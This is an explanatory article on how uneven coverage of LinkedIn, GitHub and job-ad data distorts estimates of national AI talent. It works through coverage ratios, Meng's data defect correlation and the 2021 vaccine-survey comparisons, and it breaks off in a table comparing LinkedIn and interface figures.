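# How platform selection bias distorts estimates of national AI talent and capability

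## What AI talent indicators count and where the data come from

Estimates of national AI talent measure how many people in a country work on artificial intelligence or have the skills to. Ministries cite them when setting visa rules and training budgets, and analysts cite them when arguing about which countries lead. Most of the figures come from websites built for other purposes: professional networks such as LinkedIn, code repositories such as GitHub, and online job boards. People and employers choose whether to appear on these sites, and the share that does so varies by country, by occupation and from year to year. An analyst who treats the people and jobs that appear there as representative of the whole country will get some countries wrong, an error called platform selection bias.

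"AI talent" has no fixed meaning in this literature. In each estimate, it means the people that the indicator counts as AI workers, and definitions differ so much that, of two careful figures for the same country, one can be more than sixty times the other.

### Why official statistics fall short

Statistical offices count occupations by assigning each respondent's job to one numeric code from a standard list and counting the jobs under each code. Workers whose occupation is not on the list are counted under related occupations. The current US list, the 2018 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), has codes for software developers, data scientists, and computer and information research scientists, but none specifically for people who build AI. A machine learning engineer could be counted under any of these three codes, each of which also includes many people whose work has nothing to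 do with AI.

Part of the difficulty is that AI is "neither a well-defined scientific field nor a distinct industry", according to the American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025). Official lists also change slowly. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, maintains the international list of occupations that many countries adapt, and the current version dates from 2008. A revision is under way, but it was on the November 2025 agenda of the UN's expert committee on classifications for information only, while several other classifications were up for decision, according to the UN Statistics Division's *UNCEISC meeting 2025* (2025).

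The United States opened its own review of the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) in June 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the final structure for 2027 and adoption by federal agencies from 2028. As of January 2026, the notice that will contain the first recommendations still had no date. The opening notice asked specifically about care workers and public safety telecommunicators, and invited the public to propose other new occupations. It did not single out AI, according to the Bureau's summary. If the revision adds an AI code, the first US figures to use it will describe 2028, with no comparable figures for earlier years.

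Australia is further along, and its case shows how long the process can take. *Emerging Roles* (2024), a report by the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, listed AI engineer in November 2024 among jobs that had recently appeared in Australian job market data or were growing fast from a small base. In August 2026 the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Consultation draft* proposed a code for the job, 273334, "Artificial Intelligence Engineer". Consultation closed on 18 September, and the new classification is due in March 2027, 28 months after the agency's report. Statistics collected under the new code will come later still. China revises its list on a separate schedule and with different categories. The 11 occupations it added in September 2026 include operators of "embodied intelligence" (AI-driven) robots, as China Daily's *China's latest job classification update highlights digital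 and green professions* (2026) reported. New national codes will not by themselves make countries comparable, because an Australian AI engineer and a Chinese robot operator are different kinds of worker.

Until AI work has its own occupation code, researchers can only estimate the AI workforce by combining existing codes. The *US AI Workforce Brief*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), selected 54 occupations that "either participate or could participate" in developing AI products and applications. These occupations employed 14 million people in 2018, about 9% of US employment. Most of that total comes from occupations included because their workers could participate in AI development.

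Official data also arrive late or lack detail. Beech (2026) reviewed the US sources in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*. The monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate is prompt but hard to narrow to a single occupation, such as computer programmers. Payroll records that link workers to employers arrive four to six months late and give a worker's industry but not their occupation. The employer survey with the best occupational detail comes out once a year and leaves out independent contractors.

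Sample size makes this worse for a small group. If one worker in 500 builds AI, a survey of 60,000 workers will include about 120 of them. Chance alone moves such a count by about 21 either way (the usual 95% margin), or 18%. If the true number grows by a tenth over the following year, the expected count would be 132, a rise of 12. The margin on the difference between the two years is about 31, so the survey cannot reliably detect that growth. Splitting the 120 by region or employer leaves counts too small to give useful estimates.

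### Three kinds of record

Unlike the surveys, platforms offer job titles in the worker's or employer's own words, very large numbers of records, and updates as often as daily.

Each record on a professional network is a career profile that the member writes, usually to find work, be found by recruiters or keep up with colleagues. O'Kane (2024), in a paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, compares the contents to a CV, with current and former job titles and the places where the person lives and has worked. Commercial data firms add education and skills. No outside party has to confirm any of it. Counting AI talent from these profiles requires a rule for which ones qualify, and LinkedIn's rule relies on the skills and job titles that members enter.

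Code repositories such as GitHub store software as projects, which are folders of files with a history of who changed what and when. Developers create projects to store their work, collaborate, publish tools or practise. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports 5.58 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025. It summarises a chapter of the AI Index, an annual statistical compendium from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The project total does not show how many people work on AI, because one person can own many projects and many people can share one. Estimating the number of people requires counting the accounts that contributed, and assigning those accounts to countries relies on a location that the account holder may not have filled in.

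An employer or recruiter writes an online job advertisement, normally to fill a post, so it records what the employer wants. O'Kane lists the details that data firms extract from advertisements, including the employer, job title, required skills and education, pay, location and how long the advertisement stayed up. Aggregators gather advertisements from many sites, often every day. Lightcast, one of the largest aggregators, also sorts them into federal occupation codes, as CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* describes, so gaps in the official list of occupations can carry over into its data. Advertisements have one advantage over profiles and code, which is that analysts can compare their totals with the vacancy surveys some governments run.

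### Four questions behind one phrase

A country's "AI talent" can mean at least four things: how many people build AI systems for a living, how many have AI skills whether or not they use them at work, how many AI jobs employers are advertising, or what the country can produce with the people it has. These can change independently. A nurse who finishes a machine learning course and lists it on a profile adds to the skills count but not to the workforce. A bank that advertises for a machine learning engineer and never finds one adds a vacancy but no worker. A dozen researchers with plenty of computing power may produce a model that a hundred researchers without it could not.

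Estimates of the size of the US AI workforce depend heavily on who is counted. CSET put it at 14 million, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 220,520 from the data company Zeki. Growth cannot explain the gap, since the later figure is smaller. CSET counted everyone in occupations that might contribute to AI, whereas Zeki counted only people with visible AI output, such as research, data depositories and new models. An engineer who tunes a company's internal fraud detector would be in CSET's total but could easily be missing from Zeki's.

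Skills and vacancies are easily confused as indicators because job advertisements contain information about both. Advertisements that mention AI have grown by nearly 29% a year on average over 15 years, against 11% for advertisements in general, according to a Brookings Institution analysis of Lightcast data covered in CBS News' *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast*. This growth is evidence that employers increasingly ask for AI skills, but it does not isolate growth in jobs building AI. The count includes laboratories hiring research scientists and may well include insurers that want their claims staff to be comfortable with a chatbot.

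Exposure to AI can also be confused with AI talent. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) introduced categories that compare occupations by their theoretical and observed exposure to AI. Much academic work similarly ranks occupations by how likely AI is to affect them, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes. Those rankings concern people whose work AI may change, so call-centre staff can be highly exposed without being AI talent.

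Policymakers often care most about AI capability, which headcounts measure only indirectly. Measures of output also rank countries differently. By Stanford HAI's count, US organisations produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 35, but China led in the number of AI publications, citations and patent grants. Companies made more than 90% of the notable models, and headcounts don't include the computing power and money used to build them.

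### Who is in the data and who is missing

The target population is the group an estimate is meant to describe, such as everyone who works in Canada building AI systems on 1 January 2026. Writing out the full definition requires deciding whether to count a doctoral student in Montreal, a Canadian engineer in Seattle, or a contractor in Toronto whose only client is in London, which a phrase like "Canada's AI talent" leaves open.

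Coverage is the share of a group that appears in a platform's data. If 10,000 people fit the Canadian definition and 6,000 of them have a profile on a platform, the platform's coverage of that group is 60%.

Incomplete coverage causes selection bias when the people or jobs in the data differ systematically from those missing. If the 6,000 people with profiles were a random draw from the 10,000, their mix of employers, ages and cities would be about right, and anyone who knew that the network covered 60% could divide by that share to recover the total. But if the 4,000 without profiles worked mostly in universities and government laboratories, an analyst using the network would overestimate how commercial Canadian AI is. A larger network of the same kind would not help, because it would add more of the same kinds of people.

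A stock is a number of people at one date, and a flow is a number of moves, hires or advertisements over a period. The 220,520 authors and inventors in the United States are a stock. CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says* reports that LinkedIn added 639,000 AI-related job postings in the country between 2023 and 2025. Those postings are a flow, and they do not represent 639,000 workers, because a post that falls vacant twice may be advertised twice. Confusing the two measures leads to misleading headlines, because a falling flow can be mistaken for a shrinking stock. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, but arrivals still exceed departures, so migration is adding to the American stock far more slowly than before.

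### One country, several ranks

Even within Zeki's data, countries rank differently by headcount than per person, as the table shows for five countries in 2025. The per-person figures for India and South Korea are approximate, calculated from headcounts and populations; the rest are Stanford HAI's.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 inhabitants | Net flow (12-month rolling average) |
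|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 64.8 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | about 3.5 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58.1 | −2.4 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110.5 | +0.3 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | about 11.5 | −1.8 |

The United States ranks first by headcount but eighth per inhabitant, while Switzerland rises from eleventh to first. India has both the second-largest stock in the data and the largest net loss of people. These statements are consistent because each uses a different unit, but a minister could cite whichever one suited their argument.

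The table omits China because Zeki identifies talent only outside China. Stanford HAI's chapter summary nonetheless describes the United States as "home to more AI talent than any other country". That may well be true under some definitions, but Zeki's figures cannot support it because they exclude China, the likeliest rival.

South Korea's figures are harder to interpret. The country leads the world in AI patents per inhabitant, but it ranks sixteenth of 21 countries in Zeki's count of authors and inventors. Per inhabitant, it falls well below Italy, which is last among the fifteen countries that Stanford HAI ranks on that basis. Perhaps a few large Korean companies file many patents with fairly small teams, or perhaps many Korean engineers publish and release their work in places that Zeki's method does not cover. Only the second explanation would mean that Zeki undercounts Korean talent.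 Distinguishing between them would require comparing the share of AI workers that the method finds in Korea with the share it finds in Italy.

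## How uneven coverage produces a wrong comparison between countries

Suppose Zeki's method found 60% of Italy's AI authors and inventors but only 20% of South Korea's. Korea would then need three times as many of them as Italy to reach the same published total. Nobody knows the real percentages, but differences in coverage like this can lead one platform to rank the same two countries in opposite orders.

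### Two formulas and two invented countries

A platform count includes an AI worker only if that person has a profile. As long as every profile carries the right label,

observed count = true count × coverage of AI workers

Concentration divides this count by the number of members the platform has in the country. That number is also incomplete, because it equals the workforce multiplied by the coverage of all workers. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

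observed concentration = true concentration × (coverage of AI workers ÷ coverage of all workers)

The term in brackets is the coverage ratio. If it equals 1, the observed concentration is correct even on a platform with few members. If AI workers are more likely to join than other people, the ratio is above 1 and the observed concentration is too high. This is probably usual on a professional network, since people who build software spend their working day online and often find jobs through recruiters.

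The table applies both formulas to two invented countries with identical workforces.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| AI workers | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True concentration | 1% | 1% |
| Platform members | 7,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Coverage of all workers | 70% | 25% |
| Coverage of AI workers | 90% | 80% |
| Coverage ratio | 1.29 | 3.2 |
| Observed count | 90,000 | 80,000 |
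| Observed concentration | 1.29% | 3.2% |

In the platform data, A has 12.5% more AI workers than B, but B's concentration of AI workers is 2.5 times A's. The countries are in fact equal. B's concentration is so high because most of its AI workers have profiles but three-quarters of its workers overall do not, which shrinks the denominator far more than the numerator.

An analyst could divide the platform's count of AI workers by the official workforce instead of by the membership. A would then show 0.9% and B 0.8%, much closer to the truth. But if a platform reached 20% of everyone in a country, AI workers included, dividing by membership would give the correct 1%, and dividing by the official workforce would give 0.2%. The better base depends on whether the coverage of AI workers or the coverage ratio varies less between the countries, and both are unknown.

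The possible overstatement is limited because coverage of AI workers cannot exceed 100%. The coverage ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the coverage of all workers, which is 1.43 at 70% coverage, 4 at 25% and 10 at 10%. For countries that meet LinkedIn's 40% coverage rule, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5.

A comparison between two countries is distorted when a platform covers one better than the other. If a platform misses 30% of AI workers in every country, every count is too low, but the ranking and the ratios between countries are still correct. Uneven coverage also leaves the ranking correct if the true gap between countries is larger than the gap in coverage. In Zeki's data, the United States has 4.4 times as many AI authors and inventors as India, so India could be the true leader only if the method's coverage of American talent were more than 4.4 times its coverage of Indian talent.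 India's lead over Germany is only 4%. If the method found 50% of India's talent and 48% of Germany's, Germany would actually have more.

### What seven million profiles are worth

Country A's estimate of 1.29% is off by 0.29 percentage points, even though its platform covers 70% of the workforce. If the platform's 7 million members were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be less than 0.01 points, which is less than a thirtieth of the actual error.

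A general formula for this kind of error comes from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the gap between the average in a dataset and the average in the whole population is always the product of three terms. For AI concentration,

error = correlation between being on the platform and being an AI worker × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation

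where f is the coverage of all workers. The correlation measures how strongly membership depends on the thing the analyst wants to estimate, and Meng's name for it is the data defect correlation. The middle term shrinks as the platform covers more of the population. The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another in the quantity of interest. For a yes-or-no characteristic that a share p of people have, it is √(p(1 − p)).

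The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let R be 1 for platform members and 0 for other workers, and let Y be 1 for AI workers and 0 for other workers. The average of Y among members minus its average in the whole workforce equals the covariance of R and Y divided by f, the share of workers on the platform. That covariance is the correlation of R and Y multiplied by their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The algebra does not depend on how people came to join, so the formula holds for any platform on which the labels are correct.

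For country A, the middle term is √(0.3/0.7), or 0.655, and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. The error is 0.00286 as a proportion, so the correlation is about 0.044.

A correlation of 0.044 would be negligible in many fields, but in country A it reflects a wide gap in membership between AI workers (90%) and other workers (69.8%). The correlation is small because AI workers are rare. Under Meng's limits, with 1% of workers in AI and 70% coverage, it cannot exceed 0.066, the value it would take if every AI worker joined. Country A's overstatement is therefore about two-thirds of the largest possible under these conditions.

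The same formula gives an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would typically be as far from the truth as the platform is. It is approximately

effective sample size = f/(1 − f) ÷ correlation²

For country A, the 7 million profiles are no more accurate than a random sample of about 1,200 workers. Such a sample would contain about 12 AI workers, and chance would typically move that number by three or four.

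The platform's data for Country B are far worse, with a correlation of 0.128 and an effective sample size of about 20. Roughly four out of five random samples of 20 workers would contain no AI workers, giving an estimated concentration of 0%. That estimate would be wrong by one percentage point, less than half the platform's error of 2.2 points.

The formula for effective sample size does not include population size. Suppose two countries both have 50% coverage and a correlation of 0.05, but one has 5 million workers and the other has 500 million. Both have an effective sample size of 400. But the analyst in the larger country has 250 million profiles instead of 2.5 million, and would report a margin of error one-tenth as wide around an equally wrong estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential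 election, where data from a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, would have been about as informative as a random sample of 400.

A large dataset can still be useful. Meng asked whether to trust a 1% survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported dataset covering 80% of the population. The larger dataset is better unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the threshold falls to about 13 times. In country A, a perfectly random survey of 60,000 workers would find about 600 AI workers, give or take 48. It would estimate the level of AI talent much more accurately than the platform, but only if it identified AI workers correctly, which current occupation codes do not allow.

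An analyst cannot calculate the correlation from platform data alone, because the data cover only members and contain no direct information about how they differ from other people. The calculation requires the true average from another source, and no country has that average for AI workers. The best evidence on how large these errors get in practice therefore comes from another subject.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

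In the first half of 2021, several organisations asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention collected counts of the doses that states had given. Researchers could therefore compare large online samples with a nearly accurate count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for three surveys between January and May.

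| Survey | Responses | How it reached people | Overestimate by mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Online panel that Ipsos recruits by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Household Pulse's intervals missed it in almost every wave. The Facebook survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran, had an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021. These results allow for some error in the CDC's figures. Even if those were off by 5%, the Facebook survey overstated uptake by at least 14 points.

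Part of the error came from who answered. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of US adults but 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its designers adjusted for age and gender, and in each survey people without a four-year degree were less likely to have had the vaccine. Education cannot explain the whole error, because the Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos chose its panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. When Bradley and colleagues adjusted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's variables, age and gender, the wave overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. This matters for platform counts because reweighting can adjust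 only for characteristics that someone has recorded.

Facebook's worldwide survey provides a real example of countries A and B. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) compares its results for India, where 40% of adults were active Facebook users, and the United States, where 87% were. Because the two vaccination campaigns began at different times, the paper uses different months for each country, matched so that the official vaccination rate rose from about 15% to about 60% in both. Over those periods, the official rate averaged 35% in India and 40% in the United States, while the survey's estimate averaged 71% in India and 51% in the United States. The survey therefore put India 20 points ahead, although the official figures put it 5 points behind.

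India's sample was especially skewed by education, since 74% of respondents had a college education after weighting, compared with 13% of Indian adults. Yet the median data defect correlation was smaller in India (0.0040) than in the United States (0.0079). India's error was still larger because its survey reached a much smaller fraction of the population, which made the middle term in Meng's formula more than six times as large. Comparisons between countries should therefore use the product of all the formula's terms, because a low correlation alone does not mean that a platform represents a country well.

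*Big data, big problems* (Reinhart and Tibshirani, 2021), a reply by the Facebook survey's designers to an early version of the vaccine study, accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination. But it argues that the effective sample size for a national average is the wrong test of a survey built to detect changes and compare places. On 27 March, the survey's ranking of US states agreed only weakly with the CDC's, but the true rates were all between 20% and 40%, so the states were hard to tell apart. In the paper's simulation, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did on that date, far more than the effective sample size of about 20 that the critics had calculated.

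The survey's state rankings became more accurate as the differences between states grew. In the published study, Bradley and colleagues measured how closely the Facebook survey's ranking matched the CDC's, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, while the survey's error in the level grew. A ranking can thus be useful even when the levels are badly wrong, but mainly for distinguishing places that differ widely, such as the United States and India in Zeki's data.

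Reinhart and Tibshirani's other objection is that some of the 17 points may come from misreporting rather than selection. Meng's formula assumes that the recorded answers are true, but some people may have claimed a vaccination they had not had. Axios–Ipsos asked instead whether the respondent knew anyone who had received the vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, which may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer honestly. Nobody tested the two wordings on the same population, so the division between selection and misreporting remains unknown. A count of AI workers has the same problem when people exaggerate their skills. Even if every worker in a country had a profile, and selection bias were therefore zero, the count could still be far too high.

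### When a trend survives

Many analysts accept that a platform's level is wrong and use it only for trends. The first formula shows when this works. Between two years,

observed growth factor = true growth factor × (new coverage of AI workers ÷ old coverage)

If coverage stays constant, it does not distort a country's measured growth rate. For example, if country A's AI workforce grows from 100,000 to 110,000 and coverage stays at 90%, the count rises from 90,000 to 99,000. The observed growth of 10% is correct, but the observed increase of 9,000 is 1,000 too low.

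A survey's error can therefore grow even when response rates stay constant, as Reinhart and Tibshirani showed with a simple model. In it, half of the population answers surveys at a rate of 2% and the other half at 0.5%, and people in the first half are twice as likely to have had the vaccine. The survey's estimate is always 1.2 times the true rate. When the true rate is 15%, the survey gives 18%, and when the true rate is 60%, it gives 72%, so the error grows from 3 points to 12. An analyst would overstate the rise in percentage points by a fifth but correctly conclude that the rate had quadrupled.

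The real data in the United States roughly fit this model. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that, for the first several months of the campaign, each state's survey estimates rose almost linearly with the official figures, but the slope differed from state to state. A bias that was fairly stable over time but varied from place to place would produce this pattern, which is a good reason to trust changes within a country more than gaps between countries.

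Bradley and colleagues concluded that the Facebook survey significantly overstated how fast vaccination was rising, while Yang and colleagues found that its week-to-week changes were far more accurate than its levels. Both findings are right. The median error was 0.7 points for the weekly change and 12.8 for the level, and the effective sample size was about 10,000 for the change and 15 for the level. But the true rate was rising by roughly 3.5 points a week, so an error of 0.7 was about a fifth of the change, and these errors mostly ran in the same direction. Over the whole period, the survey's estimates rose from 21% to 77% while the official rate rose from 16% to 62%, so the weekly errors added up to a ten-point overstatement of the total gain.

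In India, the survey understated the growth factor. Its estimates rose from 40% to 90%, a little more than doubling, while the official rate quadrupled from 15% to 60%. An estimate that starts at 40% cannot quadruple, because a rate cannot pass 100%. The gains in percentage points were much closer, at 50 for the survey and 45 for the official rate. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the bias behaves more like a multiplier or a constant addition before choosing which kind of trend to report. For counts of AI workers, the bias is a multiplier in the first formula, which favours reporting growth rates.

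Coverage often changes. If B's AI workforce stayed at 100,000 while coverage rose from 80% to 88%, the count would still grow by 10%. The lower the starting coverage, the larger this false growth can be. A platform that already covers 90% of AI workers can add at most 11% to its count by signing up the rest, but one that covers 20% could quintuple its count with no increase in the country's AI workforce. Rapid observed growth is therefore weakest as evidence of real growth in countries where the platform is still new.

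Concentration can also fall when a country's AI workforce has not changed. Suppose 1.5 million drivers, shop workers and others outside AI join the platform in B, taking membership from 2.5 million to 4 million. B still shows 80,000 AI workers, but its concentration falls from 3.2% to 2%. A reader would think B had lost more than a third of its AI intensity, when the only change was that more people outside AI had joined the platform.

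Changes in how people describe themselves can distort the comparison in a similar way, even if a platform's membership and coverage stay the same. The number of AI workers counted on a platform depends on how many of them use words that the counting rule includes. If 60% of A's AI workers with profiles used those words one year and 75% the next, because "AI engineer" had become a more fashionable title than "software engineer", the count would rise by 25%. People outside AI can have an even larger effect because there are so many of them. Country A has 6.91 million members who do not build AI. If 1% of them added an AI skill after a short course and the rule counted them, the total would rise by 69,100, or 77%.

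Trends in job advertisement data can also be distorted, for similar reasons. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica (2026), in *Analyzing Non-Random Selectivity in Online Job Advertisements Using Eurostat Benchmark Data*, cite earlier research by Hershbein and Kahn, who found that indices of online vacancies diverged from survey measures during the Great Recession and overstated the speed of the recovery in hiring. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica explain that such distortions arise because online advertisements may overrepresent expanding sectors, such as information technology and finance, and underrepresent stagnant ones.

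Combining different sources can also distort a trend. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, a study of 34 German surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, found that seven of the eight earliest underestimated the rate among people aged 18 to 59. Across all 34, 29 were significantly wrong, and 24 of those were too high. Because early surveys tended to be too low and later ones too high, comparing an early survey with a later one would usually have overstated the rise in vaccination. A trend in AI headcount can be distorted in a similar way when an analyst joins one data firm's figure for 2022 to another's for 2026, or when a single firm changes its counting rule between those years.

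When no official total exists to check against, *Demographic research with non-representative internet data* recommends evaluating relative trends with difference in differences, which compares the change in one place with the change in another. The simplest version for AI counts divides one country's growth factor by the other's. Suppose country A's count rises by 21% and country B's by 10%, while coverage grows by a tenth in both. A's true growth is then 10% and B's is zero. Dividing 1.21 by 1.10 gives 1.10, the correct relative growth, even though both published growth rates are wrong.

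The method works only if coverage changes by the same proportion in both countries. That might be true of two countries where a platform has long been popular. It is much less plausible when the platform already covers 95% of AI workers in one country and 30% in the other, because coverage in the first can rise by only about 5% before everyone has joined.

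## Checking a count built from professional profiles

Readers often get LinkedIn's figures on AI talent second-hand, from Stanford HAI's AI Index or from OECD.AI, the OECD's website on AI policy. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on OECD.AI, defines the measures behind these figures. A check should start with those definitions, because each measure builds on the one before it.

### Who LinkedIn counts

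LinkedIn members enter their own job titles and skills. The company sorts the titles into about 15,000 occupations, then merges occupations with the same role and specialty, regardless of seniority, into about 3,600 jobs. It also recognises more than 41,000 skills. Since 2023 it has divided AI skills into "AI engineering", which includes machine learning and computer vision, and "AI literacy", which includes prompt engineering and ChatGPT.

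LinkedIn defines an AI job as one that requires AI skills, which it judges by how common those skills are among people who hold the job. Examples include machine learning engineer, artificial intelligence specialist, data scientist and computer vision engineer. The list of AI jobs is the same for every country and industry. LinkedIn counts members who hold these jobs as AI talent, although the note's description of migration also includes members with AI skills.

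Whether someone counts as AI talent depends on their job title. A data scientist who writes weekly sales reports for a supermarket chain counts, while a software engineer who trains models may not. Employers use these titles differently across countries, so a single global list of titles can overcount AI workers in one country and undercount them in another.

AI talent concentration is a country's AI talent count divided by its total number of LinkedIn members. The note advises caution with this measure because of the coverage ratio problem, meaning that LinkedIn's coverage of a country may influence the result.

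### Skill penetration

Skill penetration does not use the membership base. LinkedIn ranks the skills that members of an occupation list using TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies how often a skill appears in the occupation by a factor that is close to zero for skills that appear everywhere. Microsoft Word therefore ranks low, and skills peculiar to the occupation rank high. Penetration is the share of AI skills among the top 50. If four of the top 50 skills for engineers are AI skills, the penetration rate is 8%.

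That 8% is the share of engineers' top 50 skills that are AI skills, not the share of engineers who have AI skills. A skill that only one engineer in twenty lists could reach the top 50 if few people outside engineering list it. The measure is also coarse, since one more AI skill in an occupation's top 50 raises its rate by two points.

To compare countries, LinkedIn divides each country's penetration by the global average for the same occupations. If only two occupations in Peru have AI skills, the global average covers only those two. Suppose their rates are 10% and 6%, against global averages of 5% and 3%. Peru's relative penetration is then 2, the same as a country with double the global rate in forty occupations. A country can therefore score high even if few of its occupations have AI skills.

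If a million drivers joined LinkedIn in one country, its AI talent concentration would fall, but its engineers' skills would stay the same. Penetration is therefore a useful check when two countries have very different coverage. It still depends on which engineers have profiles. If they mainly work for multinational companies, penetration will reflect their skills rather than those of all the country's engineers.

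### Migration and hiring

When a member changes their location from Paris to London, LinkedIn records a migration. To compare countries, it calculates

net AI talent migration = (arrivals − departures) ÷ LinkedIn members in the country × 10,000

In small countries, a few people can produce a large rate. A country with 400,000 members and a rate of 5.23 per 10,000 members would have gained 209 people. The timing of moves is also uncertain. Brown (2024), in *Using social profiles for analytics*, a presentation for the European Training Foundation, notes that people update their profiles only occasionally, often because they are looking for work, so the data always mix old and new information. Someone who moves abroad for a new job has a reason to update their profile, while someone who goes home without a job may leave it unchanged for months.

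Published versions of the same rate can differ. Stanford HAI has two charts of net AI talent migration for 2025, both credited to LinkedIn. Luxembourg's rate is 5.23 in one and 7.76 in the other, and Canada's is 1.23 and 0.07. Anyone quoting a rate needs to identify the chart. Germany gains AI talent in both charts, but in Zeki's data it loses authors and inventors. Germany could be losing researchers while gaining engineers, or one of the sources could be wrong.

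Definitions can also change within a long series. Until 2019 the migration measure included only members with AI skills, but since then it has also included those with AI job titles. Since 2023 it has excluded AI literacy skills. A change in the measure across either date may therefore come from the new definition.

LinkedIn's relative AI hiring index divides the growth in the AI hiring rate by the growth in the overall hiring rate. Since both rates use the same country's members as their base, changes in membership cancel out. But the index also rises when other hiring falls. If AI hiring stays flat while overall hiring falls by 20%, the index is 1.25, which is easy to misread as a 25% increase in AI hiring.

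### The 40% rule

LinkedIn's sample includes countries where its membership equals at least 40% of the labour force and it records at least 10 AI hires in any given month. LinkedIn makes an exception for India, which falls short of 40%, because of the country's growing importance in the world economy, but warns that the Indian figures may give a less complete picture.

The 40% rule limits how far concentration can be overstated, because the coverage ratio cannot exceed 2.5 at 40% coverage. This limit holds even if some members are students or pensioners, because it uses only the total number of members. But it assumes that everyone LinkedIn labels as AI talent is an AI worker.

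In 2025 Israel had the highest published concentration of AI workers, at 2.10%, followed by Singapore at 1.82% and Luxembourg at 1.60%. Under the rule, the true concentrations could be as low as 0.84%, 0.73% and 0.64%, which are the published figures divided by 2.5. If AI workers are at least as likely as other workers to join the platform, the true concentrations are no higher than the published figures. The three ranges overlap, so the rule cannot determine the countries' true order.

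Fairly ordinary differences in coverage could reverse the order of Israel and Singapore, the top two countries. Suppose 90% of AI workers are on LinkedIn in both countries, but the platform covers 60% of all workers in Israel and 70% in Singapore. LinkedIn data would then overstate AI concentration by a factor of 1.5 in Israel and 1.29 in Singapore, and the true concentrations would be 1.40% and 1.42%. Israel's figure is 2.2 times that of Cyprus, which is fifteenth with 0.95%, and this gap is also within the maximum overstatement of 2.5. However, reversing that order would require an extreme combination in which LinkedIn covers barely more than 40% of Israel's workers but all of its AI workers. An analyst can narrow the range by dividing a country's LinkedIn membership by its official labour force to estimate coverage. At 80% coverage, the maximum overstatement is only 1.25.

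India and Canada both had a measured concentration of 1.01%. Canada's true figure should be at least 0.40%. India's lower limit depends on a coverage figure missing from the note. Its true concentration could be as low as 0.20% at 20% coverage, or 0.10% at 10% coverage. The Indian figure should not appear in the same ranking as Canada's without a warning beside it.

Brown's comparison of British profiles with conventional labour market data gives some evidence of the likely size of the error. Managers and professionals held 70% of the profiles but only 45% of the jobs. Their coverage ratio was therefore 0.70 ÷ 0.45, or 1.56, and they were 2.9 times as likely as other workers to be in the data. If AI workers are covered at the same rate as other professionals, a British concentration that used those profiles as its base would be about 56% too high. That error is serious, though the ratio is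 well below the limit of 2.5. Brown's data came from a collection of 262 million social profiles worldwide, so LinkedIn's ratio may differ.

### Interface's count from Revelio data

*Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), from the German think tank interface, uses data from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles public professional profiles, job postings and related sources. The September 2025 dataset covers 616 million people, of whom interface identified about 1.6 million as AI workers. The analysis includes 84 countries, each with at least 1,000 AI workers.

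A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned each profile to a tier. Tier 0 contains people in non-technical roles in the AI industry and people who know about AI but work in other fields. Tier 1 contains software and data professionals, and tier 2 contains people who develop, apply or research deep learning and other advanced methods. Germany had nearly 25,000 people in tier 0, more than 75,000 in tier 1 and more than 17,000 in tier 2. "Germany's AI talent" could therefore mean about 117,000 people or 17,000, depending on whether the count includes tiers 0 and 1.

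Interface divides its counts by the number of inhabitants. The table compares its results for five countries with LinkedIn's concentration.

| Country | LinkedIn: AI talent as a share of members, 2025 | Interface: AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2.10% | 3.10 |
| Singapore | 1.82% | 6.94 |
| Luxembourg | 1.60% | 3.18 |
| Ireland | 1.31% | 4.19 |
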